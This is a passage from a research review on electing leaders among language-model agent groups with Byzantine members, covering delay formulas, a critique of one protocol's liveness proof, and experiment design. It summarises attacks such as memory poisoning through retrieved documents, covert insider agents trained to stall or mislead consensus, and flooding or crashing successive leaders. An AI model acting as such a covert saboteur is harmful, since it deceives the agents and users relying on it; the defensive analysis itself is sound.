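An agent that the attacker controlled from the start can behave perfectly until it leads. *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony* (2025), a study of how groups of servers choose leaders, describes this as normal under conventional leader schedules, where Byzantine servers wait for their turn and then disrupt progress. A clean record as a follower is therefore weak evidence that an agent will lead honestly.

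An agent that an attacker compromises during operation has a good record because it was honest until then. The effects may also appear long after the compromise. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a document, retrieved in a routine search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing unusual visible at either moment. Researchers have paid little attention to slow attacks on coordination between agents. Chu sorted 116 papers by target and timescale, and only 6.3% of the resulting classifications concerned slow or dormant attacks on coordination, the wider ecosystem or governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the percentage is approximate.

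In the third case, an attacker cuts off an honest leader by flooding its connection with junk traffic, so the leader looks silent or slow to its followers. In Clement and colleagues' tests, one flooding client crashed the prototypes of Zyzzyva and of Castro and Liskov's protocol, while Aardvark's throughput fell from 38,667 to 7,873 requests a second. Aardvark held up better because each server has a separate network card for client traffic and one for each fellow server. Prime helps less because its guarantee on delay may lapse for as long as a flood lasts.

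A separate private channel would also help the group tell whether its leader is under attack. If the leader responds there but not on its public address, a flood is the likely cause, although a malicious leader could fake this behaviour. Excluding a flooded leader would be a mistake, because the group would lose an honest member and the attacker could move on to the next leader.

A predictable schedule helps an attacker who floods or compromises leaders. If the agents lead in a published order, the attacker knows which agent to target and roughly when. They can direct all their traffic at the current leader and switch targets when the leader changes, or prepare to compromise an agent well before its turn. The schedule helps less if the attacker already controls an agent, because that agent will get its turn anyway.

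If an attacker moves from leader to leader, the fault limit also no longer caps the number of failed attempts at consensus, unless the group hides the order of leaders or makes it hard to predict. Suppose seven agents lead in turn and the design tolerates two faulty ones. An attacker who floods only the current leader never disables more than one agent at a time, but all seven can fail when it is their turn to lead.

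### Why a language-model leader is harder to judge

A database server does a routine task that other servers can repeat to compare the results, and recent throughput is a reasonable guide to how fast the next leader should be. A language-model leader that is not under attack may still be slow because it was given a hard question, or give a poor answer because it can do no better.

A follower could mistake an honest leader's failure for sabotage, because honest leaders often fail. *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, a 2026 conference paper on systems in which one agent plans the work and assigns it to others, treats that agent as the bottleneck even without an attacker and traces the systems' fragility mainly to that agent's own breakdowns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, of which 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. In CaptainAgent, one of the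 systems it covers, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task.

It is hard to tell which agent caused a failure, even with a full record of the run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of diagnosis, coordinating or planning agents caused 18–29% of failures. For Magentic-One, a system with a central coordinator, the automated diagnosis was only 38% accurate on failures that the coordinator had caused. It also found the faulty step in 8% of cases when the error came early in the run, compared with 52% when it came late.

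An honest leader may also pass on somebody else's false answer. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes coordinators that accept a single subagent's result without cross-checking it, so whoever controls that subagent controls the output. It reports this weakness in 78 traces, or 53.1% of its sample. The label "attack" overstates this evidence. In one trace, the coordinator planned four retrieval steps, carried out none and answered from memory.

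One rejected proposal is not enough to identify a Byzantine leader, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two of seven agents are Byzantine, and the group rejects 20% of honest leaders' proposals and all of Byzantine leaders' proposals. After one rejection, the chance that the leader is Byzantine is 67%, so a rule that excludes agents after one rejection would exclude an honest agent one time in three. A second rejection raises the chance to 91%. But if the group rejects only half of Byzantine leaders' proposals, one rejection and one acceptance leave the chance at 38%, not far above the initial 29%. Honest leaders' proposals are also rejected more often on hard questions, so two rejections in a row may be due more to the questions than to the leader.

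When followers answer the question themselves, they can judge the leader more fairly against their own response times and answers than against its past record, though this comparison cannot show the leader's motive.

### What attacks on central agents have measured

Most recent experiments concern either an ordinary group member or an agent in a central position, such as a supervisor. Very few involve a leader as defined here, which is an agent whose proposal needs a quorum and that loses its position if the proposal fails.

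In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) put an insider among three honest agents running on GPT-4o. The honest agents started at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to gather at one position. They succeeded in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with an insider instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and 83% with an insider trained for this purpose by reinforcement learning. The average run took 4.32, 4.56 and 4.91 rounds respectively.

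Each of these settings had 500 runs, enough to show that insiders do harm. The three-point difference between the two insiders could be due to chance. In one mix of personalities, the honest agents reached agreement more often when the trained insider was present than when there was no attacker. The task is simple and the group had no leader, so the half round that the trained insider added is weak evidence of how much harm a bad leader can do.

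Berdoz and colleagues also tested groups with Byzantine agents, again without a leader, and found that they failed mostly by losing liveness rather than by making invalid decisions. In debates about questions with a right answer, insiders can do more harm. The trained insider in *Persuasion from Within* (2026) reduced accuracy to 25.4%. Filtering incoming messages helped only partly, because the insider's messages were well formed and persuasive. Training the honest agents against such attacks worked much better, giving an accuracy of 71.3% without an attack and 68.8% under one. The insider did the most harm when connected to every honest agent, and none when connected to a single agent at the edge of the network.

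Other studies confirm that position matters. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compared groups of six agents built on six families of models. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star, where every other agent communicates only with the centre. The rate was 33% when every agent was connected to every other, and 24% when the attacker was one of the outer agents in a star. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) concludes that well-connected agents are the most efficient targets. The attackers in that study were ordinary agents that never changed their opinion.

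In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied fixed supervisors in two software frameworks for multi-agent work, CrewAI and LangGraph. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. When they planted it with the supervisor, every agent in both frameworks came to rely on it. When they planted it with a worker, only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph did. A supervisor can therefore contain a worker's error, but nothing in these frameworks reliably contained an error that started with the supervisor.

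These results probably overstate how easily an elected leader can get a false answer accepted, at least where followers judge the question independently and can vote no. They also don't measure how many attempts such a leader could waste, because nobody replaced the central agent when it failed.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), language-model agents elected leaders in simulated social dilemmas. Groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare and survived more than twice as long as leaderless ones, but the study did not test attacks on the leaders. Jo and Park's criticism of leader-driven systems concerns hostile leaders. Lee and colleagues make the same point about Trusted MultiLLMN, where they expect several Byzantine leaders in a row to force resource-intensive re-elections.

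## Calculating the delay from bad leaders in a row

The time a group loses to a run of bad leaders depends on how many attempts fail before an honest agent leads and how long each failed attempt lasts. The calculations below assume that every honest leader succeeds. Real delays will be longer, because followers sometimes vote an honest leader down and because, as Berdoz and colleagues found, groups can fail to agree even without a Byzantine agent.

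The example throughout this calculation is a group of ten agents, three of them Byzantine (*n* = 10, *f* = 3). Followers give up on a silent leader after 120 seconds, and an honest leader needs 60 seconds to reach a decision.

### Counting the failed attempts

If no agent leads twice before all the others have had a turn, each Byzantine agent can spoil only one attempt, so at most *f* attempts fail. Castro and Liskov get this limit by numbering the replicas from 0 to *n* − 1 and making the leader of attempt *v* the replica whose number is the remainder of *v* divided by *n*. An honest leader therefore arrives by attempt *f* + 1, after at most *f* leader replacements. *OrbitBFT* (2026), a consensus design for satellites, uses the same rule but puts the limit at *f* + 1 replacements, one more than necessary.

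The average is much lower than the maximum if the group draws a fresh random order for each question. Take one Byzantine agent, D, together with the *n* − *f* honest agents. D spoils an attempt only if it comes before every honest agent in the order, since otherwise the group has decided before D's turn. Each of these *n* − *f* + 1 agents is equally likely to come first, so D spoils an attempt with probability 1/(*n* − *f* + 1). Adding up the probabilities for all *f* Byzantine agents gives

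average failed attempts, random order without repeats = *f*/(*n* − *f* + 1).

In the example this is 3/8, or 0.375.

A group can also draw each leader independently, so that an agent that has just failed may lead again. Each draw picks a Byzantine agent with probability *f*/*n*, and the first *k* draws all do so with probability (*f*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Summing this over *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives

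average failed attempts, independent draws = *f*/(*n* − *f*).

In the example this is 3/7, or about 0.43. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average is (1 − *p*)/*p*. This formula also holds when honest leaders sometimes fail.

The two averages are close, but long runs of failures are more common with independent draws. The probability of at least three failures in a row is 2.7% with independent draws and about 0.8% with a random order without repeats. Runs of four or more have a probability of 0.8% with independent draws and are impossible without repeats.

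A group that keeps one fixed order, and starts each question where the last one ended, also averages *f*/(*n* − *f*) failed attempts per question. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, every cycle of ten attempts contains three failures and seven decisions. One question in seven has all three failures if the Byzantine agents are next to each other in the order, while three questions in seven have one failure each if honest agents separate them.

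When the group has the minimum size, *n* = 3*f* + 1, both averages stay below one half for any *f*, but the maximum grows with *f*. With 100 agents and *f* = 33, a random order without repeats leads to 0.49 failed attempts on average and 33 at worst.

### From failed attempts to seconds

If *k* attempts fail, each failure takes *T* seconds and the successful attempt takes *S* seconds, the delay is

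*kT* + *S*.

In the example, a random order without repeats gives an average of 0.375 × 120 + 60 = 105 seconds. The worst case is 3 × 120 + 60 = 420 seconds. For the group of 100 agents, the average is 118 seconds, but the worst case is 67 minutes.

Many protocols double the timeout after each failure. If the timeout is too short for the current network, every honest leader fails too, and doubling ensures that it eventually becomes long enough. The delay is then

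*T*(2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1) + *S*,

or 120 + 240 + 480 + 60 = 900 seconds after three failures.

Miller, Xia and colleagues point out in *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols* that doubling the timeout can also slow recovery after the network is working again. Suppose three honest leaders time out during an outage of 840 seconds, and the network recovers just as a crashed agent becomes leader. The timeout is now 960 seconds, so the group waits another 16 minutes for the crashed agent even though the network is working.

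A bad leader can stall the group while still taking part in debate. In Jo and Park's model of a debate protocol, the group tries up to three rounds with the same leader before replacing it. If each round lasts 60 seconds, a bad leader takes up 180 seconds, and three in a row delay the decision to 3 × 180 + 60 = 600 seconds. If each of the seven honest followers makes one model call per round, the failed debates also waste 63 calls.

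If the 120-second timeout restarts in every round, a bad leader could stay silent for three full timeouts, and the worst case would be 1,140 seconds despite the limit on rounds. A single deadline for the whole attempt prevents this.

| What a failed attempt costs | Average, random order without repeats | Worst case, no repeats | Average, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 105 s | 420 s | 111 s |
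| 120 seconds, doubling after each failure | 116 s | 900 s | 150 s |
| Three debate rounds of 60 seconds | 128 s | 600 s | 137 s |

If each leader is drawn independently, the delay has no upper limit, because a run of bad leaders can be any length. If the timeout doubles after each bad leader, the average delay is *Tf*/(*n* − 2*f*) seconds, which is finite only if fewer than half the agents are Byzantine.

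### When the attacker picks targets during the protocol

These averages assume that the attacker chose which three agents to corrupt before the group drew its leaders. Researchers call this static corruption. An adaptive attacker can wait to see who leads before choosing.

Suppose the attacker can take over any agent instantly and permanently, but only three in total. They take over each new leader until they have used up all three. If no agent leads twice, exactly three attempts fail and the decision takes 420 seconds. The random order no longer helps, because the attacker doesn't need luck to have their agents come first.

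Independent draws do worse here. Until the attacker controls three agents, every attempt fails, since each draw picks either an agent they already control or a new one that they take over. Collecting three different agents takes 10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 = 3.36 draws on average. After that, the usual 3/7 of an attempt fails before an honest agent leads. The total is 3.79 failed attempts, or 515 seconds. The general formula is

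*n*/*n* + *n*/(*n* − 1) + … + *n*/(*n* − *f* + 1) + *f*/(*n* − *f*).

The speed at which an attacker can take over a leader also matters. *Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) analyses permanent corruption that takes effect either immediately or only after the longest possible message delay. The slower attacker is too late if the group draws its leader at the last moment and the leader sends its proposal at once. But if a language-model leader starts writing only after it is appointed, the attacker has the length of a model call to take it over. If all agents write their answers before the draw, the leader is exposed for much less time, though it can still be attacked while it collects votes.

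As with flooding, the limit on failures disappears if the attacker can release one leader and move on to the next. Abraham and colleagues call this a mobile crash, and prove that a single one can permanently stop a protocol that uses one leader per attempt. At the start of an attempt, the attacker crashes the leader before it sends anything, then revives it but delays its messages until the voting deadline has passed. Only the leader can vote for the proposal in time, so the attempt fails. The attacker can then crash the new leader in the next attempt.

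The attack works even if no agent is Byzantine. In the example, a one-hour attack uses up 30 leaders, or three turns for each of the ten agents. The agents reach a decision only after the attack ends, the followers have waited out the current timeout if necessary, and an honest leader has led for 60 seconds.

Such attacks predate language models. *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (Gafni and Losa, 2023) revisits a 1980s result by Santoro and Widmayer. The result concerns a model in which one process per round may fail to send some of its messages, and all other messages arrive on time. No deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in this model, with or without a leader.

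A post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2024) gives a short proof. An agent is a pivot if the group would decide one way with its messages and the other way without them. The proof starts with a group in which every agent's input is "no" and changes the inputs to "yes" one at a time. The group's decision must flip at some point. In one of the two situations on either side of the flip, the agent whose input changed is a pivot, because the others could not tell the two situations apart if that agent fell silent. The rest of the proof shows that an attacker can always delay some or all of the pivot's messages to bring the group to another situation with a pivot one round later, and can repeat this forever.

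In a group without a leader, the attacker may have to work out or guess which agent is the pivot. If the attacker guesses, even a randomised protocol that stops after *c* rounds has an error probability of at least (2*n*)<sup>−*c*</sup>/2, which is one in 16,000 for ten agents and three rounds. In a leader-driven group, the attacker targets the leader instead.

An attacker who controls the network can do the same without crashing any more replicas. Miller and colleagues start with one crashed replica in Castro and Liskov's protocol. Their attacker delays messages whenever a working replica leads, then delivers everything quickly when the crashed one leads. When they tested this on a small Python implementation, the replicas kept asking for new leaders but never installed a working one. Because the timeout doubles, the attacker has to delay messages for longer and longer. Castro and Liskov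 rule out this attack by assuming that an attacker cannot delay honest replicas indefinitely.

| What the attacker can do | Standard fault model | Failed attempts without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Control *f* agents chosen in advance | Static Byzantine faults | At most *f*, average *f*/(*n* − *f* + 1) in random order |
| Take over up to *f* agents during the protocol and keep them | Adaptive, permanent Byzantine corruption | At most *f*, and exactly *f* if takeover is immediate |
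| Silence the current leader, release it and silence the next | Mobile crash or omission faults | No limit while the attack lasts |
| Delay the messages of each honest leader for as long as needed | Asynchronous network | No limit while the attack lasts |

A mobile attacker may also control an agent for a while, not just silence it. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) describes models in which the attacker can move between machines but compromises only a limited number at a time. In one model, a machine detects when the attacker has left and can avoid sending messages based on corrupted data. A language-model agent with a poisoned memory may not detect this, so the number of unreliable agents could grow past *f* even though the attacker controls only a few at a time.

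A random draw can restore a limit on the average delay if it happens late enough. In Abraham and colleagues' protocol, several leaders send proposals in the same attempt, and a random draw after the vote determines which proposal has priority. Suppose two honest leaders send proposals and the attacker can crash one of them. The attacker has to choose before the draw, so it misses the leader with priority at least half the time. On average, at most one attempt then fails before one succeeds, which in the example is a delay of at most 180 seconds.

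That bound requires both leaders to be honest when the attempt begins. If some leaders may already be Byzantine, and new corruption takes effect only after a delay, a protocol that draws two leaders at the start of each attempt needs at most 4.5 attempts on average, including the successful one.

### Testing Trusted MultiLLMN's liveness theorem

In their preprint on Trusted MultiLLMN, Luo and colleagues give the probability of success within *k* attempts as

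1 − (*f*/(3*f* + 1))<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *f* = 3, this probability is 70% for one attempt, 91% for two and 99.2% for four. The formula is correct if each leader is drawn independently from the 3*f* + 1 agents, with every agent equally likely to be chosen, because the probability that all *k* leaders are Byzantine is then (*f*/(3*f* + 1))<sup>*k*</sup>.

But in the proof the same leader keeps retrying, with no random draws. A Byzantine leader is still Byzantine on the next try, so the attempts are not independent and multiplying their probabilities is wrong. Even if the first leader was chosen at random, the group has a 70% chance of an honest one, and retrying does not improve it.

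The actual chance may be lower if an attacker runs a popular agent, since users choose the first leader. The leader also controls the retry timer, so there may be no second attempt if the leader stops responding.

The formula does not fit an honest leader either. Luo and colleagues attribute an honest leader's failed votes to network delay, and the probability of a delay does not depend on the fraction of Byzantine agents.

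In the preprint's flow chart, the leader changes after a failed prepare vote, but Byzantine leaders can keep naming one another as successors, so the probability of success again stays at 70%. The table compares the rules for ten agents, assuming a randomly chosen first leader in each case.

| Rule for the next leader | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw, as the formula requires | 70% | 91% | 97.3% | 99.2% |
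| Random order without repeats | 70% | 93.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Same leader retries, as in the proof | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Failed leader names an accomplice, as the flow chart permits | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The formula holds only if the followers have their own timers and can replace the leader without its help. A source of randomness that no agent controls must draw each new leader from all 3*f* + 1 agents, with equal chances and independently of earlier draws. The attacker must also be unable to corrupt or silence a leader after the draw. If each agent's chance of being drawn is proportional to its voting weight, the Byzantine agents' share of the weight replaces *f*/(3*f* + 1).

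Attempts can also fail because messages arrive late. Luo and colleagues claim liveness under partial synchrony but describe message delays as bounded by a known time, which would make the network synchronous if the bound always held. If it holds only from some unknown moment, all earlier attempts may fail, so the count *k* has to start after that moment.

Choosing leaders in a fixed order without repeats is a simpler fix. The followers still need timers, but they don't need a shared source of randomness, and success within *f* + 1 attempts is certain once the network is stable. This also fits the proof better, because Luo and colleagues claim a maximum time for success, which independent draws cannot guarantee.

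Luo and colleagues state that any response from an honest agent will eventually enter a block. Neither repair preserves this guarantee, because once the leader changes, the group votes on the new leader's answer and may never return to the earlier response. The repaired protocol guarantees only that the group eventually accepts some answer, which is all that liveness requires.

### Why the same count costs more than in a database

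Three failed attempts cause a minor delay when the timeout only has to cover network messages. Abraham and colleagues simulated 100 machines around the world with voting deadlines from 200 milliseconds to four seconds. Each attempt in their protocol lasts three deadlines, so three failed attempts take between 1.8 and 36 seconds. With the 120-second timeout in the example, three failed attempts take 360 seconds, 10 to 200 times as long.

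The timeout for agents has to allow for the slowest honest model as well as network delay. Jo and Park recommend setting it conservatively because agents may run different models. However, raising the timeout from 120 to 180 seconds adds three minutes to the worst-case delay in the example, even if honest leaders still finish in 60 seconds.

A database can also keep an honest leader for many requests. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, a leader stays in place until the others suspect it, so the group may wait through a few timeouts once and then process thousands of requests under an honest leader. A group of agents that draws a new order of leaders for every question risks those timeouts each time. At an average loss of 45 seconds per question, the group loses 12.5 hours to bad leaders over a thousand questions handled one after another.

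## Measuring the delay in experiments

The delays calculated so far use invented values for the timeout and for the time an honest leader needs, and they assume that honest leaders always succeed. Experiments could replace these with measurements, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks the elected leader of a running group of language-model agents. Existing studies cover separate parts of the problem.

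### Jo and Park's comparison

Jo and Park measured how long a group takes to settle one user request as the number of Byzantine agents grows. Their system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score them all and pick the best. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine, while the time for two leader-driven baselines rose roughly linearly with the number of Byzantine agents.

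Jo and Park simulated the communication patterns of BlockAgents and Trusted MultiLLMN rather than running the systems themselves. The baseline modelled on BlockAgents keeps each leader for up to three rounds of debate, while the one modelled on Trusted MultiLLMN changes leader after every failed vote. Jo and Park assumed the worst case, in which Byzantine agents lead one after another.

Under these assumptions a straight line was almost inevitable, because the delay formula gives one whenever all failed attempts last equally long. The experiment therefore illustrates the formula but does not test it. The useful measurement would be the slope, which is the number of seconds one bad leader adds when real models do the work. Jo and Park plot the baselines as curves but give no values for them. If all rounds last equally long, the debate baseline should rise three times as steeply as the other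 baseline.

The figure of 221 seconds is also hard to interpret. Jo and Park start timing DecentLLMs when the evaluators broadcast their scores, so the figure excludes the time the workers spend writing. But sending a few score sheets and combining them should take only seconds. The total probably includes model calls or fixed waiting times, but Jo and Park don't break it down. They also don't say when they start timing the baselines.

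The flat line for DecentLLMs depends partly on what the Byzantine agents did. The workers among them inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and the evaluators gave full marks to Byzantine answers and zero to honest ones. Jo and Park do not mention any silent agents. A silent agent would make the others wait for a timeout, but three would add no more delay than one, because the group waits for all of them at once. With silent agents, the line would probably rise once and then stay flat, so DecentLLMs would keep its advantage over a system that has several bad leaders in a row.

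Comparing against the worst case reveals little about typical delays. In the earlier example of ten agents, three of them Byzantine, a silent leader delays the group by 120 seconds and an honest one needs 60 seconds to reach a decision. The group therefore decides after 180 seconds if only the first leader is silent, and after 300 if the first two are. With these timings, it would take longer than 221 seconds only if its first two leaders were both Byzantine, which happens for 6.7% of questions when the order is random. The timings come from different systems, so they don't show which design is faster, but the example shows that an experiment should report how often long delays occur as well as how long they can get.

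Timing one request also doesn't measure how much the delay depends on the question. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, the median of three commercial models took 4.4 seconds per round on school mathematics and 29.4 seconds, almost seven times as long, on competition problems.

### A simulation of radio links

Luo and colleagues simulated the latency of Trusted MultiLLMN on a wireless network. They modelled the time messages spend in transmission and left out the time that models need to write and judge answers. In their formula an attempt takes

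2*nT*,

where *n* is the number of agents and *T* is the latency of one radio channel, not a timeout. They set the bandwidth to 15 kilohertz, the channel capacity to 15 kilobits per second and the transmission rate to 10 kilobits per second.

If capacity and rate are per hertz of bandwidth, their channel equation gives about 5 milliseconds for a message that arrives 99% of the time. A whole attempt among four voting agents then takes about 43 milliseconds. Ruan and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds for one round of school mathematics, which is about a hundred times as long.

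Trusted MultiLLMN was faster in the simulation than Castro and Liskov's protocol and two later ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer leader re-elections, because votes pass more easily when untrusted agents carry little weight. But their formula has no term for failed votes, a second leader or the voting weights, even though the simulated latency changed with the weights. The simulation must include something the formula omits, presumably repeated attempts.

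The simulation can therefore show, at most, that a voting rule which passes more proposals needs fewer re-elections, but not how much delay a re-election adds when real models are used. It also treats a lost message and a vote against the leader as the same event, and Luo and colleagues do not mention leaders that stall on purpose.

Even the claim about fewer re-elections holds only for some groups. Luo and colleagues report that latency falls when trust is distributed more unequally, because votes then succeed more often. Under their own formula for a successful vote, unequal trust raises the chance of success only if each follower approves with a probability below two thirds, and lowers it above that. For ten agents with equal weights that each approve with probability 0.8, the formula gives an 85% chance of success, which falls towards 50% as the weights become more unequal. Luo and colleagues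 justify their claim by noting that the mean trust weight, 0.1, is below two thirds, but the threshold applies to the probability of approval. A group whose followers usually approve sound proposals would therefore have more re-elections with unequal weights.

### Groups that stall without a leader

Berdoz and colleagues did use real models in their tests of leaderless groups. In each round of the game, every agent proposes a whole number between 0 and 50, gives a short justification and sees all the other proposals. It then votes to stop or to continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome is valid only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

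The researchers ran each configuration 25 times. Without Byzantine agents, the overall success rate was 41.6%, but it varied widely with the model and group size. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Adding a single Byzantine agent to a group of eight honest ones made the success rate collapse, mostly because of timeouts.

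Part of this stalling may come from the vote to stop. With eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, ending the game takes eight of twelve votes. If the Byzantine agents vote to continue, as their instructions recommend, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. A group could agree on a number and still time out because one honest agent did not vote to stop.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game without a vote to stop. They checked only whether all honest agents held the same number after the last round. Without Byzantine agents, fifteen honest agents running a small model with 3 billion parameters agreed in 60% to 90% of games. More rounds did not reliably help. With six Byzantine agents, every game failed, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

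Anand and Pappas then had ordinary program code remove the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. In one set of ten games with no Byzantine agents, it rose from 60% to 100%, so much of the stalling came from how the models responded to scattered proposals and did not require attackers. In the other games, the attacks were easy to filter because the Byzantine agents pushed towards the ends of the range, which the code cuts off. An attacker who proposes values inside the honest range could evade the filter.

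Suppose an experiment adds bad leaders to a group of language-model agents, and 60% of attempts to reach agreement stall. That result alone wouldn't show how much of the stalling the leaders caused, because the group might stall almost as often with honest leaders. The experiment needs a control that separates stalling caused by the leader from stalling caused by the agents' own failure to agree.

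### Attacks on the leaders of other systems

*S-Bus* (2026) describes a data store shared by language-model agents and reports the closest experiment involving such agents. The store runs on several servers, which elect a leader with Raft. In each trial, one agent reads an entry, the experimenters kill the leader, and the servers elect another. A second agent then changes the entry, and the first tries to save work based on the old version, which the new leader should reject. This tests whether the store remains consistent after a change of leader, but the leader is a database server that proposes no answers, and the trial does not measure how long a group of agents waits for a decision.

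Aegean would be the most suitable system for a direct test, and experiments on conventional systems show how to design one. *Blockchain Communication Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an attack on running blockchains. The experimenters read the logs to find the current leader, then drop 75% of the packets it sends and receives. They submit 200 transactions a second for 800 seconds and attack only between seconds 133 and 266. Each run therefore has an undisturbed period before the attack for comparison and a long one afterward to show whether the system recovers.

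*Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols* (2026) adds a control that distinguishes a slow leader from a slow network by comparing HotStuff, a leader-driven protocol, with FIN, which has no leader.

| Added delay | HotStuff | FIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 s | 3.20 s |
| 400 milliseconds, leader only | 9.90 s | 3.0–3.2 s |
| 100 milliseconds, all machines | 4.28 s | 5.64 s |

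When only the leader was slow, the leaderless protocol hardly changed, while HotStuff became almost eighteen times slower. When every machine was slow, both protocols slowed down, but HotStuff remained faster. Someone who measured only HotStuff would see a large increase in delay in both cases and could not tell whether the leader was the cause.

### Choosing the runs to compare

A test for language-model agents can combine these ideas. The table uses the earlier example of ten agents with a quorum of seven. The expected times assume that every honest leader succeeds, so longer measured times suggest another cause of delay.

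| Run | Who is faulty | Who leads first | Expected time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nobody | An honest agent | 60 s |
| Bad followers | Three Byzantine agents | An honest agent | 60 s |
| Bad leaders | The same three agents | The three Byzantine agents, one after another | 420 s |
| Everyone slowed | Nobody, but all model calls take 30 seconds longer | An honest agent | 60 s plus 30 s for each call the group has to wait for |
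| Moving attack | Nobody, but the attacker silences whoever leads | An honest agent | No decision until the attack ends |

The run with bad followers matters most, because Byzantine agents do harm even when they never lead. Suppose each honest follower approves a sound proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An honest leader that needs six more votes gets them 99% of the time if all nine followers are honest. If three of the nine are Byzantine and refuse, all six honest followers must approve, and the chance drops to 53%. Without this run, the experimenter would blame bad leaders for delays that the same agents cause as voters. The harm from leading is the difference in delay between the runs with bad leaders and bad followers.

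The experimenter should then vary the number of bad leaders from zero to three. In the example, silent leaders should produce delays of 60, 180, 300 and 420 seconds. A steeper rise would mean that replacing a leader takes longer than the timeout alone, perhaps because the election itself sometimes fails. If each additional bad leader adds more delay than the one before, the timeout probably grows after each failure.

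Experiments also need to vary the order of the bad leaders, at least between placing them next to each other and spreading them out. *Cassandra* (2026), a paper on a protocol for conventional replicas, includes a test that puts faulty replicas at chosen positions in the order of leaders, so that a proposal may pass from one faulty leader to the next before the group can commit it. All the protocols lost throughput except Castro and Liskov's, which kept its throughput only because the experimenters did not make its leader faulty. Such a result depends more on which agents the experimenters corrupt than on the strength of the protocol.

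How faulty leaders behave matters as much as how many there are. *Dugong* (2026) reports that crashes and conflicting proposals cause different delays in a family of blockchain protocols where several leaders propose at once. Crashed members stop voting, which lengthens every round, but the group can skip a crashed leader's proposal. A leader that sends conflicting proposals keeps the rounds fast but splits the vote, so the group can neither accept its proposal nor skip it, and later proposals have to wait. A test that only crashes leaders would miss this second kind of delay.

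For language-model agents, the test should cover all five ways in which a leader can spoil an attempt, from silence to false vote counts. A plausible but flawed proposal should get the most runs, because the followers' models have to judge the proposal and results from conventional systems are least useful in this case.

Software for injecting such faults already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a chosen agent's model calls or its messages to another agent. The tool marks the delay in the record of the run, so an experimenter can check afterwards that the fault hit the intended agent at the intended time. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists other tools, including NetEm, which delays, drops, duplicates and corrupts real network traffic. To keep targeting the leader as the role passes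 between agents, a tool must read the current leader from the protocol's log, as the attack on the blockchains did.

Attacked and unattacked runs should use the same questions, models and load. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses predetermined faults and the same set of random seeds for all the methods it compares, so that conditions match. Load matters because queues also lengthen delays. With no attack and one request arriving per second, Aegean averaged about 325 seconds on competition mathematics problems, and one request in a hundred took more than 772 seconds.

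### What to record

The time to decision should run from the user's request to the first accepted answer. *BALLAST* (2025), a study of timeouts in Raft, warns that timing a single successful election can miss repeated failures and the disturbance that follows them. If two elections fail and the third takes two seconds, a log of successful elections shows only those two seconds, though the user may have waited minutes. The length of each attempt and election is also worth recording because it shows where the time went.

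Average throughput can also hide the damage. In another test from *Cassandra*, faulty replicas delayed proposals and messages by 50 milliseconds. Throughput fell only slightly, but HotStuff's latency rose by nearly 300%.

Some runs will not end in a decision, and the experimenter must report their share separately. Suppose 20 of 25 runs decide in 60 seconds and the experimenter stops the other five, still undecided, after 600 seconds. The average over the decided runs is 60 seconds, which makes the attack look harmless. Counting the stopped runs at 600 seconds raises the average to 168 seconds, which is still too low because those runs would have gone on longer. It is more informative to state that 20% of runs were undecided after ten minutes, and to give the median and the slowest tenth of all runs.

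Researchers should also record why each undecided run failed. Counting timeouts, rejected proposals, missing votes and split elections lets researchers distinguish an inactive leader from followers who could not agree. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, for example, it would help to know in how many of the groups that timed out the agents already held the same number.

The number of model calls measures costs that waiting time leaves out, such as the cost of calls wasted when a bad leader prolongs a debate. The count should include calls that the system cancels partway through, since the operator may have to pay for them.

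Finally, the experimenter should check whether the accepted answer is correct. A group could reach decisions faster under attack because its followers approve bad proposals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 29,000 runs with injected faults in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Lee and colleagues compare the accuracy of individual agents before and after they communicate. The same comparison would show whether a bad leader misled the group or its members were already wrong.

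### How many runs are enough

A test with 25 runs, the number Berdoz and colleagues used for each configuration, can miss a failure that occurs quite often. If a run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 25 runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup>.

This chance falls to 5% when

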